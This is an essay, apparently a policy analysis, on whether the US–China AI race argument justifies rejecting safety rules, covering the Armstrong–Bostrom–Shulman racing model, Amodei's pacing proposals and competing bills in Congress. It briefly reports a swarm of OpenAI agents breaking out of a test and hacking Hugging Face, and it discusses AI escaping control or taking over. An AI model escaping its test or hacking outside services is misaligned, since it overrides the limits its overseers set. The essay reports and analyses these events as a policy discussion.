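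President Biden's AI order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, later cited R1 as proof that Trump was right, saying the order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. But R1 can't have been the reason for the revocation, which Trump had promised during his campaign. The order mostly required large developers to file reports and didn't require them to wait for approval.

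The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It tells agencies to look for rules that hold AI back and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding federal money. It also calls for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden that might burden AI companies.

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that supporters said the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Republican-led and Democratic-led states kept regulating anyway, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

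The companies that made the argument usually wanted something specific. Meta funded the American Edge Project, whose chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead." OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan, including in a request for looser copyright limits on training data.

The recommendation also stayed the same when views of the U.S. lead changed. In early 2025, Sacks argued for fewer rules because R1 showed that the race was close. In September 2026, Trump argued against a slowdown because the United States was ahead, telling reporters, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (quoted by Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Both could be right if safety rules always slow development more than their benefits justify, but then the size of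 the lead has little bearing on whether to adopt them.

### Do rules slow only the leader?

There is a serious case against safety rules that slow American developers. American law binds those developers but does little to control a model that a Chinese laboratory publishes for anyone to download. The best public American model was only about three months ahead in December 2026, so a delay of a few months could erase the lead. Users who got tired of waiting might also switch to Chinese models with weaker safeguards, such as GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks.

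A safety rule's effect on the U.S. lead depends on whether it delays releases or slows development. Suppose the lead is 90 days and testing adds 30 days to each release, but developers work on their next model in the meantime. The lead in released models falls to 60 days and stays there. A rule that slowed development itself by 10% would shrink the lead by about 36 days every year, eliminating it in two and a half years.

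The case also wrongly assumes that Chinese developers have no rules to follow. Since 2023, Beijing has required companies to register chatbots and similar services and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. Those rules mostly concern political content, so they may slow Chinese developers without making their models much safer.

Abiri, who teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law and is affiliated with Yale, accepts the goal of national security and asks whether deregulation achieves it. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that every month gained does more for security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He thinks this view depends on three assumptions.

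The first is that deregulation can produce a lasting lead. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If rivals catch up that quickly, skipping tests to save a month achieves little. But a month's delay also uses up a larger share of a short lead. That month would matter a great deal if AI were about to start improving itself rapidly, and Abiri wrote before the acceleration of 2026.

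The second assumption is that rules slow innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. He credits environmental standards with helping to create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a foreign carmaker has to meet the same standards as domestic ones to sell cars in a country, while a foreign publisher of an open-weight model often doesn't have to follow a country's rules for its model to be used there.

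The third is that moving faster without safeguards makes a country more secure. Abiri replies that deregulation would leave countries open to cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation in the near term. Later it could put biological weapons within reach of small groups, and eventually it could lead governments to deploy AI they can't control. This is his most convincing reply, because an American model that helps someone make a biological weapon endangers Americans no matter how far behind China is.

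### A model of safety in a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned the pressure to cut corners into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed, so a team's score is

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI. The chance of a disaster is then 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the other team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

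Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.7, the follower has 0.5, enmity is 0.5, and both teams know these numbers. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win by choosing a level just under 0.4. Winning this way is worth almost 0.4 to the follower on average, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the follower cuts its safety and wins.

The leader therefore has to lower its own level until the follower has nothing to gain by undercutting it. That happens at 0.4, where the follower can expect 0.2 whether it wins or loses. The leader wins the tie, with a 60% chance of disaster. In general, for two teams that know each other's capabilities:

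winner's safety = gap in capability ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

| Gap | Enmity | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

A near tie is dangerous because the follower can win by giving up only a little safety. Strong enmity also makes a race dangerous, since the worse losing is for the follower, the more risk it will accept to avoid losing.

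More information can also make the race more dangerous. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5. Cutting safety by another 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by about one percentage point, but the added risk of disaster would exactly cancel the gain. If both capabilities are public, the winner's safety level equals the gap between the two capabilities, which averages one third. The average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because small gaps are more common than large ones and teams that know they are nearly tied give up almost all their safety.

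The same model can show the effect of a law that sets a minimum safety level of 0.5. The table uses the first example again, with a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5.

| Who has to obey the law | Who wins | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
| Only the leader | Follower | Just under 0.3 | About 70% |
| Both teams | Leader | 0.7 | 30% |

Under these assumptions, a safety law that binds only the leader lets the follower win and makes disaster more likely, as opponents of domestic rules fear. A law that binds both countries produces more safety than it requires. Since the follower can't go below a safety level of 0.5, the leader can choose 0.7. The assumptions therefore count against a rule for one country but support an agreement between the two.

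The model leaves out a great deal. Its teams choose once and can't inspect, sabotage or bargain with each other. It also assumes that they know exactly how dangerous their choices are and that safety always slows development, though Abiri disputes the second assumption. The model rates enmity on a scale from 0 to 1, but nobody can measure enmity between Washington and Beijing that way.

Later work changed the finding about information. In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager assumed instead that a higher score only improves a team's chances, and compared teams that knew their own and their rivals' capabilities with teams that knew only their own. Knowing both was usually safer, because some teams found they were too far apart to need to compete. It was more dangerous only when a small lead almost guaranteed victory.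 Whether publishing test results makes the race safer may therefore depend on whether being first would settle the contest.

In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues found that the length of the race also matters. When developers could reach supremacy soon, those who ignored safety won at society's expense. In a longer race, society gained from more risk-taking under some conditions, and strict safety rules then did harm.

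### Amodei's plan to slow down within the lead

In the model, a leader that is far enough ahead can still be careful. Amodei built a policy on a similar idea. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that transparency laws and chip controls were "not enough" but had seemed to be all that was possible. On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly.

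He gave two reasons. Around the summer, AI had begun to drastically speed up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then.

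His plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic promised to do so at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need the government's help, since competitors that agree to hold back may be breaking antitrust law. Third, the United States and its allies would seek an agreement with China.

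Dario Amodei argued that American companies could slow down only to a limited extent until China agreed. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes him as writing that any slowdown is "limited by the lead" over authoritarian countries. To protect that lead, he wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools from China and act against smuggling, distillation and remote access.

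The timing is a problem for this plan. Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety work, but a three-month lead allows only a three-month slowdown. Anthropic thinks the lead could reach 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington acts quickly. But a new chip control usually takes a year or more to affect Chinese models, and Amodei expected the danger from agents within a year. Tighter controls might allow a slowdown in 2028, but they would come too late for one in early 2027. American companies may have a longer lead in private models than in public ones, though outsiders can't check this.

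On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law. Parekh describes them in more detail:

- Developers would assess the risks of a frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, before any release.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and the government could block a release or even a training run.
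- Outside evaluators would work inside each company, as bank supervisors do.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- An agency would block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching safeguards.

Anthropic adopted a version of the speed limit, waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. A company that made four new models a year and got nothing done during each wait would lose 56 days. The actual loss should be much smaller, because staff can keep working with the previous model.

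Amodei still supports chip controls and endorses the three chip bills in the annual defense bill, but he seems less worried about the U.S. lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Amodei now argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay hours later. They called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes. Developers would raise these limits only as safeguards were shown to work. Parekh notes that they didn't say who would enforce the limits.

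### Beijing's answer

Two days after the September essay, China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

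The state-run Global Times quoted Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology policy commentator, as saying that Amodei admits he needs China's cooperation while proposing to hold China back and widen the American lead. It also quoted Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

The Armstrong model partly supports Xiang's complaint. Chip controls widen the gap, which should make the race safer, but they may also increase enmity. If a control widened the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 and raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the winner's safety would still be 0.4. Amodei's plan reduces the danger only if controls do more to delay Chinese developers than to antagonize Beijing.

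A Chinese refusal in September may not be final. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) think China's position could change as its own companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their models. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI risks, and in November Xi agreed with Trump on undefined "minimum guardrails" for superintelligence.

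Any deal would have to settle who stays ahead. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks Washington must be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. Under Amodei's September rule, by contrast, American companies would slow down only as long as they stayed ahead.

### Critics at home

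Trump rejected a slowdown the day after the September essay. He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning of dangers that "won't happen", though he accepted that some regulation might be necessary. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump's allies dismissed the warnings as exaggerated or self-serving. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the November proposals also met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

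Other critics want stricter rules but don't trust Amodei to write them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he believes Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of his plan benefits Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf writes that bank supervisors can do their job because the law puts them inside the banks. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill, and might want a much better-paid job there, could end up like Enron's auditors, Arthur Andersen.

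Amodei partly addressed this in November by asking Congress to require evaluators. METR, one of the groups he suggested, has published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, but Anthropic decided which evidence METR could publish.

Shultz objects that Amodei gives no evidence that Chinese developers neglect the risk of losing control of AI. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what the lead is in. This matters if companies may slow down only by the length of the lead, because that length depends on what is measured. The American lead in cybersecurity, for example, was about twice as long as the overall lead. Bauschard adds that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but assumes that AI in China will obey the government that owns it.

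Anthropic's lobbying has raised doubts too. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before the House and said it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Six weeks later, Amodei was asking for the government to have the power to block training runs.

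### Have companies spent their leads on safety?

OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before its release in March 2023, when no other company had a comparable model on the market. By April 2025 it had close rivals, and the Financial Times reported that testers sometimes got only days to examine its new models. This fits the claim that a lead gives a company time to be cautious. But most of the pressure on OpenAI came from other American companies, and chip controls on China don't reduce that pressure.

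Anthropic also used a lead for safety when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release. Zhipu matched the model's hacking ability about five months later, so the decision gave defenders roughly that long to prepare. But Anthropic kept developing new models and had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by June.

OpenAI disclosed in November that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

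Companies have quite often used a lead to delay a release, but rarely to slow their research. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, though the company's leaders talk about caution more than most. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field".

No single company controls the national lead. If Anthropic stopped work for three months, OpenAI would pass it long before a Chinese laboratory did. Leicht warns that if even one major developer refused to slow down, the danger would be almost as great as before. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement asking for tools to pace automated AI development deliberately. Singer says such tools would let companies prove they are keeping their promises, but the science behind them is still at an early stage.

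### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Trump's belief in the race hadn't ruled out every safety measure. By then, the White House had created a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence and given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. AI chief executives had also signed a White House accord that backed steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators.

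Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that members of Congress had three serious proposals to choose from. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Main difference from the others | What it could delay |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Models that the regulator blocks |
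| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | Every release it covers |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Development as well as release |

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act used the race to argue for regulation. When Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original version in July, he said it would ensure that "the United States remains the global leader in AI" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). That version was also meant to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The revised version, from the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two bills. A year earlier, the White House and much of the industry had said such laws would help China.

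The China objection applies differently to each bill. The FRONTIER Act would cause the least delay, since most models could presumably go ahead. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make American companies wait for approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Companies might lose customers to Chinese models during the wait, but they could still work on their next model.

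The objection applies most strongly to the SAFE AI Act because limits on capability growth would slow American research itself. The act is also the closest of the three to what Amodei wants. Its effect on the American lead would depend on how strict the limits were and whether Beijing accepted similar ones. None of these laws could do much about open weights published abroad, although American regulators could act against Chinese companies that sold AI services in the United States.

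None of the three is likely to pass soon. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own bill before the new Congress met. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Trump would still have to sign whatever they passed. Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take effect only 18 months after enactment. Even if it became law in January 2027, that would be July 2028, about half a year after the date by which AI would be doing nearly all of Anthropic's research, according to Todd's extrapolation.
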